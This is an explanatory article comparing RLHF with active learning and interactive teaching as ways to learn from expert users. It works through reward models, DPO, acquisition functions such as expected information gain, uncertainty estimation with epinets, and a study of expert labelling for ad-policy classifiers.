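# Learning from expert users: active learning and interactive teaching as alternatives to RLHF

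## How does RLHF differ from active learning and interactive teaching?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to produce outputs that match people's recorded preferences. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of it. A designer must write the rule for computing that reward, and nobody knows how to write one for a hospital discharge letter or a contract clause. RLHF replaces the rule with a statistical model of human preferences. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace the idea to two groups who independently proposed learning from comparisons between behaviours in 2011. RLHF has since become a standard stage in training large language models, the systems behind chat assistants.

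RLHF usually collects its comparisons in bulk from paid annotators. This suits training a general-purpose assistant, but it works less well with experts such as tax lawyers or radiologists, who have little time for labelling, apply subtle standards, and often disagree with equally qualified colleagues. Active learning and interactive teaching look like a better fit for them. In active learning, the model selects which cases a person judges. In interactive teaching, a person sees what the model does and responds with corrections, demonstrations, explanations or chosen examples, and the model adapts as they go.

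### The RLHF pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure for language models. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on demonstration answers written by people, which produces a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This model then generates two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to the same prompt $x$, and an annotator marks the better one. Annotators are asked to compare answers mainly because people find it much easier to pick between two candidates than to write an ideal answer from scratch.

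Next the developers fit a reward model, a model that predicts how highly people would rate an output. It is often a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. No annotator ever supplies such a number, so the developers need an assumption that connects rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance of preferring one output to another is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

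$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training finds the reward model $r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable. It does this by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all comparisons, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one.

Suppose the reward model gives two summaries of a patient's record rewards of 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1 and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts a 73% chance that an annotator will prefer the first summary. If the annotator picks it, the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator picks the other summary, the loss is about 1.31 and training pushes the rewards in the opposite direction nearly three times as strongly. Rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would have given the same predictions.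 Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, not their overall level, so if annotators see only bad summaries, the data won't show that the summaries are bad.

In the last stage the developers train the language model $\pi$ to earn high reward, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y)\;-\;\tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

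The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new model's distribution over answers has moved from the old one, and $\tau$ sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. Because the reward model is only an approximation, training without the penalty tends to find outputs that the reward model scores too highly. Most early large systems used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that changes the model in small steps.

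The objective has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$. If the reference model produces each of the two summaries half the time, then with $\tau = 1$ the trained model produces the first summary 73% of the time, just as often as annotators prefer it. With $\tau = 0.5$ the share is 88%, and with $\tau = 0.1$ it is above 99.99%. With a weak penalty, the model therefore almost never produces the second summary, even though annotators preferred it in 27% of the comparisons.

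*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO, which trains the language model on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. The derivation runs the exact solution backwards. Solved for the reward, it reads $r(x,y) = \tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \tau\log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss in the language model's own probabilities:

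$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

If $\tau = 0.1$ and the model has doubled the probability of the winning answer and halved that of the losing one, the bracket equals $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. The implied preference is then $\sigma(0.139) \approx 0.53$, so training keeps raising the winner's probability relative to the loser's. In the original experiments, DPO performed as well as PPO-based RLHF or better, with almost no tuning. It simplifies the optimization but uses the same comparisons and the same Bradley–Terry assumption.

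### What the usual practice takes for granted

The person in this pipeline has a narrow job, and the narrowness costs more when the person is a professional.

In RLHF, annotators do not choose which cases they judge. Prompts come from a pool, and if the pool holds a hundred routine items for every hard one, annotators mostly judge routine items. A developer with a large hired workforce can compensate by ordering more labels, but a hospital department cannot hire a second senior radiologist to make up for the hours the first spends confirming the obvious.

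Each answer also carries little information. A choice between two outputs carries at most one bit, and a choice among four, the format in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, carries at most two. A surgeon who rejects a draft operative note because it omits the blood loss gives the same answer as one who rejects it because of the phrasing. Sometimes the answer is nearly useless. Cui, Koppol and colleagues, in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, describe a warehouse robot that asks its teacher to rank two equally bad ways of gripping an object. The teacher may struggle to choose, and has no way to express how the robot should grip it.

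Cui and colleagues describe four types of teaching interaction. The teacher can show the desired behaviour, categorize an output using a fixed set of labels, sort several options by preference, or evaluate the learner's actions piece by piece, which includes correcting them. Standard RLHF uses sorting, almost always with two options. A correction provides far more information than such a comparison because it shows where the learner went wrong and gives an alternative the person would have accepted.

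RLHF comparisons also record which output a person preferred but not why, so the reward model has to infer which property of the outputs drove the choices. If the summaries a doctor preferred also happened to be longer, a preference for length fits the data as well as a preference for completeness. Large, varied datasets break up many such coincidences, but forty comparisons from one specialist will not. A single sentence of explanation from the specialist might be enough to tell the two preferences apart.

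The remaining assumption is that all annotators share one underlying preference mechanism. Liu and colleagues point out that this follows from the Bradley–Terry formula above, which has a term for each output but none for the person who answered. In real datasets, annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and ignoring these differences can bias the estimated reward. If two pathologists draw the line for a borderline lesion in different places, their answers would be treated as contradictory evidence about one reward function, and the fitted line would fall somewhere between theirs, possibly where neither would defend it. It is also hard to decide whose judgment the model should learn in such a case.

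### Expert users and hired annotators

Annotators are interchangeable partly because developers select and instruct them to be. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that presented InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It chose them with a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired to check whether the model suited people who had not trained it, agreed 77.3% of the time. The paper describes these rates as quite high for such a complex task, and they are about what careful selection and instruction can achieve.

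Researchers on the 2019 project had sent Scale AI instructions and about 100 example comparisons they had made themselves. They agreed with each other on only about 60% of four-way choices, compared with 25% expected by chance. Because even the people who defined the target partly disagreed about it, it was hard to check whether the annotators were doing their job.

Even a specialist hired to label data for RLHF differs from an expert user, a skilled professional who uses the system in their own work and whose judgment it should learn. A physician whom a company pays to label medical answers knows much more than a general annotator, but she applies a standard somebody else wrote to cases somebody else picked, and she will never use the outputs. An expert user applies their own standard, which may not be written down anywhere. They have also had no onboarding, and answering each question takes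 time away from their job.

The statistical target also changes. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) treats each user's preferences as specifying a separate task, so recommending articles for Pat is one task and recommending them for Avery is another. On that view, pooling answers across users averages out their mistakes but also blends different tasks. Blending may be the only workable choice for a chat assistant with a very large number of users, but the blend is usually the wrong target for a model that drafts one law firm's contracts.

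The methods also differ in evaluation. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warns that it is "perilous" to test a model with the same workforce that trained it, because a good score shows that the model fits those people's judgments but not whether the judgments capture what matters. An expert user is more likely to notice when they don't, because the work goes out under the expert's name.

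### Two axes for placing the methods

Researchers often classify these approaches by who controls the learning. In *Human-in-the-loop machine learning*, Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues (2023) write that the system keeps control in active learning, while human domain experts have it in machine teaching, the study of how to choose or construct examples for a learner. They place interactive machine learning between the two, with closer exchange between people and the system. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) similarly divides the approaches by the role people play. Active learning treats them as oracles that supply labels, while machine teaching treats them as teachers who guide a model towards particular knowledge.

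Interactive teaching here covers machine teaching by a person who stays in the loop, along with less formal kinds of correction. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari et al., 2022) compares it to a tennis lesson. The coach demonstrates a stroke, watches the attempt, shows what a better one would look like, suggests a different angle and now and then praises a good decision. The coach sees the effect of each remark and fits the next one to it, which a recorded demonstration cannot do.

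Researchers use these terms inconsistently. *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images* (2024) lists RLHF as an example of interactive machine learning, because human feedback shapes the model while it learns. Kaufmann and colleagues define RLHF broadly enough to include corrections, advice and natural language, so much of interactive teaching counts as RLHF under their definition. The contrast only makes sense if RLHF means the narrower pipeline described above, which is what most people mean by the term when discussing language models.

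Li and colleagues offer a classification that depends less on what the methods are called. They treat every method as a way of getting a task specification from a person, and place it on two axes. The first is whether the method is passive, so that the person supplies everything at once, or interactive, so that later queries can depend on earlier answers. The second is whether the person can only label examples or can respond in free form.

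| | Examples | Free-form |
|---|---|---|
| **Passive** | Supervised labelling: the person labels a set of cases | Prompting: the person writes instructions |
| **Interactive** | Active learning: the model picks each next case in light of earlier labels | Open-ended questioning: the model asks questions and the person answers in their own words |

Standard RLHF belongs near the top left of the map, with comparisons in place of labels, because the annotator's last answer has no influence on the next pair. It moves some way down if the developer keeps collecting fresh comparisons on the updated model's outputs. Interactive teaching takes up the whole bottom row, but the map doesn't show who takes the initiative. The learner may ask the user a question, or the user may spot an error and fix it unasked. Both are interactive, but the difference matters a good deal to a busy person.

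The argument for the free-form column is that stated preferences and examples can be ambiguous. Someone who says they enjoy reading tennis articles may follow the professional circuit or may want a better serve, and a few sample articles might not settle which, but one question would. Li and colleagues tested language models that ask such questions, under the name GATE. They framed the aim as a trade-off, minimising $\alpha \cdot C + \beta \cdot A$, where $C$ is the time and effort the person spends on the specification and $A$ is the gap between the model's decisions and the ones the person would have made. With hired annotators, $\alpha$ is an hourly wage, but with expert users $\alpha \cdot C$ can be the dominant term.

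### How far the methods are alternatives

RLHF is a training procedure that uses a set of comparisons to change a model. Active learning is a rule for choosing data, so neither replaces the other, and developers can combine them. Kaufmann and colleagues discuss active learning as a part of RLHF, in their chapter on collecting labels. Liu and colleagues describe the combination as a problem of experimental design, in which developers with a fixed annotation budget must choose which comparisons people should judge and which people should judge them. The learner scores the candidates with an acquisition function and requests a label for the one that scores highest. The reward model and the optimization can stay the same.

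Interactive teaching is closer to a real rival to RLHF because it needs an expert who is present and paying attention, while RLHF depends on collecting feedback without that. Kaufmann and colleagues restrict their survey to methods in which the system does not wait for the person and the person need not be present continuously, which they believe is key to making the approach practical and efficient. Even so, RLHF can use the data that teaching produces. For example, when an expert corrects a draft, the two versions form a comparison in which the corrected one is known to be better. Active learning and interactive teaching therefore replace only the default way of collecting feedback for RLHF, in which people who know nothing of the model's weaknesses judge whatever pairs happen to come up.

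### The threshold example

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple problem to show how much a better choice of cases could reduce the number a learner needs. For example, a credit officer approves every application that scores at or above some cut-off $\theta^*$ on a scale from 0 to 1. A learner has to locate the cut-off to within 0.001, using only scores labelled "approve" or "reject".

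If the scores are drawn at random, the learner can only narrow the cut-off to somewhere between the highest rejected score and the lowest approved one. With $n$ random examples, the typical spacing between scores is $1/n$, so reducing the error to 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 labels.

An active learner can find the cut-off by bisection. It first asks about 0.5. If the officer rejects, the cut-off must be higher, so the learner next asks about 0.75. Each answer halves the remaining interval, so after 10 questions its length is $2^{-10}$, slightly less than 0.001.

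A teacher who knows the cut-off needs two examples. If it is 0.62, she shows a rejection at 0.6195 and an approval at 0.6205, and any cut-off consistent with both is close enough. The differences in the number of labels needed grow quickly with precision. For an error of one in a million, random labelling takes about a million labels, bisection takes 20, and the teacher still needs two.

Goldman and Kearns, in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, define the teaching dimension of a class of concepts as the minimum number of instances a teacher must reveal to identify any target in the class uniquely. For a cut-off on a continuous line, this number is infinite, because no finite set of examples can identify a real number exactly. Suh, Zhu and Amershi (2016), in *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training*, therefore allow a tolerance, which reduces the number to two. They also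 show that the teaching dimension never exceeds the number of queries an active learner needs. This is because a successful active learner's queries and their answers form a set of examples that teaches the concept, and the teaching dimension is the size of the smallest such set.

The VC dimension, a measure of how rich a class of concepts is, governs learning from random examples. *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (2020) points out that it can be arbitrarily far from the teaching dimension. For a flat boundary in $d$ dimensions, Zhu and colleagues put the VC dimension at $d+1$ and the teaching dimension at 2, if the learner always places its boundary halfway between the nearest opposing examples.

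A teacher cannot always just state the rule, as in "the cut-off is 0.62". Zhu and colleagues argue that people often know how the right rule behaves in every case without being able to write it in the learner's terms. Someone who wants to extract certain facts from web pages can recognise each instance and pick excellent examples, yet have no idea how to specify the extraction model. Most professionals are in this position, so they do not quite have the knowledge that the two-example figure requires. Two is best read as a minimum, because an officer who can recognise a good application may not know her own cut-off to three decimal places, and may have to try cases on herself before she can teach it.

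### Where the saving shrinks

Bisection discards half the range after each answer, so a single early mistake can permanently send the search into the wrong half. Asking redundant questions reduces this risk. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) shows that if each answer is wrong with probability $p$, finding a position among $n$ takes about $\log_2 n/(1-H(p))$ queries, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. For $n = 1{,}000$, this is 10 queries with perfect answers, 19 when one answer in ten is wrong, and 84 when three in ten are.

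Those figures are optimistic because the formula assumes that errors are independent. A person who misjudges a case today will probably misjudge it the same way tomorrow, so asking again adds little. Bisection also concentrates its questions near the cut-off, where cases are hardest to judge. Suh and colleagues cite a lower bound for cases where even the best rule available to the learner has an error rate $\nu$. The number of queries then grows at least as fast as $(\nu/\varepsilon)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the extra error one will tolerate. If $\nu$ is ten times $\varepsilon$, that factor is 100, and the logarithmic saving is lost. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) gives a more encouraging result. It proves that, under a widely used noise model due to Tsybakov, active learning with any class of finite VC dimension always needs fewer labels than random sampling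 once the required precision is high enough.

With more dimensions, active learning can lose even more of its advantage if one class is rare and the learner doesn't know where to look for it. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* gives an example in which the data lie on a circle and a straight line separates the positive cases from the negative ones. Suppose that everything is positive except a thin slice containing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data. The slice could be in any of $1/\varepsilon$ places, and a question about one place reveals nothing about the others. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a learner has to try about 500 places for an even chance of finding the slice, whatever its strategy. When the two classes are more balanced, the learner can find a case of each kind with a few random questions and then locate the boundary by bisection. Active learning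 also keeps its exponential advantage in high dimensions if the boundary passes through the centre of a uniform ball of data, and *Active and Passive Learning of Linear Separators under Log-Concave Distributions* (2012) extends this result to a wider family of well-behaved distributions.

Professional work is full of rare cases, and a person can supply examples of them that a questioning strategy would have to search for. Suh and colleagues studied how to learn a range of acceptable car prices when both ends are unknown. Their active learner needed 26 queries, 14 of them to find one acceptable price. A teacher who offers one acceptable price at the start makes that search unnecessary. In the same way, an auditor who remembers a real fraud can give it to the learner as a first example.

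The two-example lesson also depends on the teacher knowing how the learner learns. Zhu and colleagues describe a teacher who wants to convey the rule $y = 2x$ and supplies one correct example, $x = 1$, $y = 2$. A learner that fits by ordinary least squares gets the slope right. A learner that uses ridge regression, a common variant that pulls estimates towards zero, learns a slope of 1 when the strength of that pull is 1. To teach this learner the correct rule, the teacher has to show it the false example $x = 1$, $y = 4$. A professional who corrects a language model has no such formula for how it learns, so they can't calculate which correction to give.

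Suh and colleagues measured how well ordinary people handle the threshold problem. They recruited 481 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for a threshold task and a range task, and dropped those who mislabelled any item. In the threshold task, participants had to teach a robot assistant that they would accept any car priced at \$19,000 or below. Two examples, \$19,000 and \$19,001, are enough to teach this, whereas the active learner asked 14 questions. Among participants who chose their own examples without help, 31.6% gave the optimal pair and 39.5% stopped before they had specified the cut-off. Some believed that the robot also needed a typical example from the middle of the range, and others thought it was looking for a lower limit as well. These participants had been told the exact target, which was a single number. The task is harder for an expert who can only partly articulate their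 standard and has to teach a far more complicated learner.

Using fewer examples doesn't necessarily take less time. In the range task, participants answered the computer's queries at 17.3 labels a minute and produced their own examples at 2.8 a minute. The whole task took about a minute either way, 63 seconds when the computer chose the examples and 56.5 seconds when the participants did. Participants made fewer labelling errors on examples they had entered themselves, 2.2% compared with 4%.

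Both papers suggest fixes. Suh and colleagues let the person supply up to the optimal number of examples and then had the active learner take over. This cut the average number of labels on the threshold task from 14 to 6.6 and limited the damage a poor teacher could do. Showing people an ideal lesson for a different cut-off also raised the share who taught optimally. Zhu and colleagues propose that a teacher who is unsure of the learner should quiz it by asking for a prediction on a new case, infer from the answer how it is generalising, and choose the next example accordingly.

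## How does a model decide which question is worth an expert's time?

In the threshold example, the best next question was always the midpoint of the remaining range. Most professional judgments don't involve a range that can be halved this way. A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge letters may have ten thousand old cases and a consultant who will judge only forty of them, so the model needs a way to rank the cases.

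An acquisition function ranks the candidate questions, and the learner recomputes the ranking after every answer. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) uses this loop to question clinicians. Each question asks which of two profiles of patient outcomes is better. The profiles come from real patients, so clinicians never have to judge an impossible combination of outcomes.

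### Two reasons for being unsure

The simplest acquisition function is uncertainty sampling, which picks the case the model is least sure about. For a yes-or-no question where the model gives "yes" a probability $p$, the usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy, $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. Entropy is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$, 0.47 bits at 0.9 and 0.08 bits at 0.99.

A model can be unsure because it has seen too little data or because the case has no settled answer. More data would remove the first kind of uncertainty, called epistemic, but not the second, called aleatoric. *Beyond Labels* (2026) gives the example of asking people to classify a neutral word such as "table", where the uncertainty comes mostly from noise in the answers. Uncertainty sampling tends to select such cases, which wastes an expert's time.

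*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a network that predicts whether a random person will call a drawing a rabbit or a duck, and gives each answer a probability of 0.5. That could mean that people split evenly over the drawing, or that everyone calls it a rabbit but the network has seen too few labels to predict this. Distinguishing these cases requires a joint prediction of two people's answers. If the drawing is ambiguous, the two answers are independent, and all four combinations have probability 0.25. If the network lacks data, both people will give the same answer, so "rabbit, rabbit" and "duck, duck" have probability 0.5 each.

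### Disagreement and expected information gain

One way to find epistemic uncertainty is to train several models on the same labels, starting each from different random values, and ask about the cases on which they disagree most. This is query by committee. Expected information gain turns the disagreement into a quantity in bits. For a committee of $N$ models that give "yes" the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, it is

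$$\text{gain} = H\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} p_n\right) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} H(p_n)$$

The first term is the uncertainty of the committee as a whole. The second is the uncertainty that each member has on its own, which would remain even if the learner knew which member was right. Two members are enough to show how this works:

| Members' predictions | Entropy of the average | Average of the entropies | Expected gain |
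|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 bits |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 bits |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling scores the first three rows the same, because the average prediction is 0.5 in each. But a "yes" in the first row makes one member nine times as credible as the other and raises the predicted chance of "yes" to the same question from 0.5 to 0.82. In the third row, a "yes" changes neither the members' relative credibility nor the prediction.

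In information theory, the gain is the mutual information between the answer and whatever the learner is trying to find out. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses it to choose which pairs of variables to ask an expert about when learning a causal graph. The paper shows that this gain equals BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), a score that Houlsby and colleagues introduced in 2011.

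Whether uncertainty is noise or something another answer could reduce depends on whose answers the model predicts. Suppose half of all radiologists always recommend a follow-up scan for a certain finding and the other half never do. A model of radiologists in general should predict a 0.5 probability of a follow-up, and another answer wouldn't improve that prediction. But if the model has to learn one radiologist's standard, a single answer would show which half that radiologist belongs to. A committee of models trained on pooled labels would score that question at zero, so a learner built for one expert can't simply reuse the committee's noise estimate.

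An expert's answer can also give the model information that nobody needs. *Targeted Active Learning* therefore scores each question by how much the answer should reveal about a treatment's effect in the patients of interest, given how clinicians weigh its outcomes. A question about a trade-off those patients never face scores low, no matter how uncertain the model is about it.

### Choosing comparisons

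RLHF mostly uses comparisons, and for these the Bradley–Terry model gives the value of a question in closed form. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features of the output, such as length and completeness, and the learner wants to find the weights. Let $\Delta\phi$ be the difference between the features of the two outputs and $p$ the probability that the expert picks the first. Liu and colleagues give the Fisher information, which measures how sharply an answer narrows down the weights, as

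$$I = p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, 0.09 at 0.9 and 0.0099 at 0.99. For the same difference in features, a specialist would have to answer about 25 questions that the model already predicts with 99% confidence to teach it as much as one question at $p = 0.5$.

The information also depends on $\Delta\phi$, the difference between the two outputs' features. If two drafts differ only by a comma, the expert's choice is also a toss-up, but it provides almost no information because $\Delta\phi$ is close to zero. Larger differences provide more information until they make the answer too predictable. With a single feature of weight 1, the information is 0.20 when the outputs differ by 1, 0.42 when they differ by 2, 0.41 at 3 and 0.28 at 4. It peaks at a difference of about 2.4, where the expert would pick the same side 92% of the time. A near-tie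 is therefore not always the best question for learning how heavily the expert weighs a feature.

Optimal experimental design, an older branch of statistics, applies this to whole sets of questions. The designer adds up the information matrices of the chosen comparisons and maximises some summary of the total. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. Suppose each comparison varies either length or completeness and contributes one unit of information about that feature. Ten comparisons on length alone give a determinant of $10 \times 0 = 0$, nine on length and one on completeness give 9, and five of each give 25. A G-optimal design instead minimises the largest prediction variance among the candidates.

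Zhao and Jun (2026) object in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that both criteria depend on the width of each confidence interval but not on where it lies. An estimated reward difference of 3, give or take 2, is enough to tell which output the expert prefers, but an estimate of 0.2, give or take 0.5, could have either sign. Their greedy rule subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the margin of error, which gives −1 for the first pair of outputs and 0.3 for the second, so the learner asks about the second.

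Zhao and Jun also construct a problem with $d$ separate comparisons, where one has a small reward difference $\varepsilon$ and the rest have a difference of 1. Ignoring logarithms, a rule based only on width needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ answers, while theirs needs about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 answers compared with 200. The goal in this analysis is only to predict the preferred output in every pair. RLHF also uses the size of the differences, which determines how far training shifts the language model. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a better reward model improves the final system.

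The same mathematics can help choose whom to ask. Liu and colleagues describe models in which each annotator has a reliability $\beta$ that multiplies the reward difference. For near-ties, the information from each answer then grows with $\beta^2$, so one answer from an annotator with $\beta = 2$ provides as much information as four from an annotator with $\beta = 1$. Many of these models assume that a person is equally reliable on every kind of case, which is rarely true of specialists.

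Wu, Moraffah and colleagues (2025), in *Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget*, describe a system that chooses the question and the expert together. It estimates from each expert's publications which questions that person can answer. It learns to pick the question-expert pairs that improve the model most per dollar, with a bonus for questions unlike those it has already asked. They trained it on simulated experts, modelled on 20 biomedical authors, and tried it with five members of a drug-development team. A price per question is still a crude measure of the burden on a professional, since it leaves out the interruption to their work.

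### Spreading the questions out

Scoring each case separately works poorly when the expert wants a batch to work through. If the model is uncertain about fifty near-identical insurance claims, all fifty may top the list, even though the expert's answer on one would have settled the rest. Diversity sampling avoids this by choosing cases from across the pool.

A common version is farthest-first traversal, which starts with a random case and then repeatedly adds the one whose nearest chosen neighbour is farthest away. On a line from 0 to 1, with cases chosen at 0.1 and 0.9, it would next choose 0.5. It needs no labels or predictions, so it works before the model has learned anything. But it also selects outliers, and Vaaras, Airaksinen and Räsänen (2026) point out in *Evaluating Interactive 2D Visualization as a Sample Selection Strategy* that the most novel cases are not necessarily the most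 relevant.

BADGE, a widely used hybrid method, represents each case by how the model would change if it were trained on that case with its own best guess as the label. Uncertain cases produce large changes, and different kinds of cases change the model in different directions. BADGE then picks a batch whose changes are spread out, so the cases are both uncertain and varied.

### Estimating uncertainty in a language model

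Apart from pure diversity sampling, all these methods need some estimate of the model's uncertainty, but an ordinary network gives only one prediction per case. An ensemble gives several, using separately trained networks as the committee. Osband and colleagues note that ensembles often have ten members or fewer because larger ones require too much computation. Even ten members require a lot of computation when each network has billions of parameters.

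Their alternative, the epistemic neural network, takes an extra input called the epistemic index. Each value of the index gives a different plausible prediction from the same network, so changing it is like switching to another committee member. If the prediction hardly changes with the index, any remaining uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the case itself.

They implement this with an epinet, a small network attached to a large one. It takes the large network's internal features and the index as input and adds a correction to the large network's output. Part of the epinet is a random function that training doesn't change. The trainable part learns to cancel this function where data are plentiful but not where they are scarce, so predictions spread out where data are scarce. On the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, a network with an epinet predicted sets of labels better than an ensemble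 of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of them. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) found that the approach also improved small language models and reduced the data they needed.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, build the idea into a reward model for RLHF. They attach 100 small prediction heads, each with a fixed random part and a trainable part, to a language model with nine billion parameters. Together, the heads increase the number of parameters by less than 5%. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 responses, which make 120 possible pairs. Each head predicts the probability that one response in a pair is preferred to the other, and the system queries the pair for which these predictions vary most. Variance stands in for information gain. It is 0.16 for two heads that predict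 0.9 and 0.1, and zero for two that both predict 0.5.

In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment about water in food is positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the highest is "positive" and "Neutral." Plain uncertainty sampling might well have chosen the first pair, because it is hard to predict which of two equivalent answers a person will pick.

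The heads all use the same internal features, so their predictions can't differ over a distinction that those features leave out. A subtle point of professional style could be one such distinction. Asghari and colleagues list deeper modelling of uncertainty as future work, along with prompt selection, since their system doesn't choose its prompts. An expert who can give only forty answers may gain more from a better choice of cases than from a better choice between drafts of the same case.

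### Google's advertising-safety study

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how a team at Google looked for informative cases without an ensemble when training language models to recognise advertisements that break policy, such as clickbait. Clickbait makes up less than 1% of production traffic, and even policy experts disagree about some of it.

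A language model first labels a large set of ads as clickbait or benign, using only a written description of the policy and perhaps a few examples. The software then clusters the two groups separately and looks for overlaps between clickbait and benign clusters, which suggest that the model may be confusing them. Within each overlap, it finds the pairs of ads that are closest together but have opposite labels. If there are too many pairs for the review budget, it prioritizes those that cover more of the search space.

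Experts label the selected ads. A random part of their labels is used to fine-tune the model and the rest to test it, and then the cycle repeats. The cycle ends when the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another, or when its agreement stops improving. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. If two raters each flag 40% of ads, they would agree on 52% by chance, so a kappa of 0.56 means they agree on about 79%.

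Krause and Chang tested two sizes of Google's Gemini Nano model on an easier and a harder task. They compared each with the same model fine-tuned on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels. The expert-labelled sets contained about 400 fine-tuning examples for the easier task, collected over six rounds, and about 250 for the harder one, over five. Kappa with the experts came out as follows:

| Task | Model size | 100,000 crowd labels | 250–400 expert labels | Experts with one another |
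|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1.8 billion | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Easier | 3.25 billion | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Harder | 1.8 billion | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Harder | 3.25 billion | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The larger model improved by 55 to 65% in relative terms. The smaller one performed about as well as the baseline, but with far fewer labels. All four models stopped improving well below the level of agreement among the experts. The factor of 10,000 in the title comes from production systems with larger models, for which Krause and Chang report no kappas. In the experiments, the number of training examples fell by a factor of 250 to 400.

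They also report that expert labels reliably beat crowdsourced ones in their applications only when the experts' pairwise kappa was above 0.8. Agreement on the harder task was just below that level and the larger model still improved, so the figure is best read as a rule of thumb, though one that is hard to meet. In the infant-monitoring data that Vaaras and colleagues used, specialists reached 0.93 on a baby's posture but only 0.59 on its movements. Experts who judged the emotional tone of speech in a neonatal ward reached 0.48.

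The comparison can't show that the gains came from the choice of cases. The baseline labels came from crowd workers, whose kappa with the experts was 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one, so a model that learned the crowd's standard perfectly would still have scored poorly. The baseline data were also about 5% positive, whereas the selected sets were about 40% positive, and class balance alone can greatly affect a classifier's performance. The experts' test labels also came from the same selected pool as their training labels, which favours a model trained on that kind of borderline ad.

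To isolate the effect of selection, the same experts would have to label a few hundred ads chosen without the boundary search. A purely random sample of 400 would contain fewer than four clickbait ads, so it would be a very weak baseline. A fairer baseline would sample randomly from both the ads the first model had flagged and those it had passed, in proportions that gave the same class balance as the ads chosen by the boundary search.

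The test sets were small as well. The harder task had about 150 test ads, with 40% positives, so a kappa near 0.38 has a standard error of roughly 0.08, and the gain is less certain than it looks from the percentage. The gain on the easier task, which had about 250 test ads, is more certain.

### Chosen and random cases with the same labellers

Studies that keep the source of the labels fixed and change only how examples are selected tend to find smaller reductions in the number of labels needed. In 200 simulated comparisons on 257 labelled molecules, *MolQuery*, a system that predicts whether a lipid can be synthesised, reached its target accuracy after an average of 68 labels with active learning and 85 with random selection. The simulations had a label for every molecule, but in the project's real annotation campaign only 97 of 150 molecules received one.

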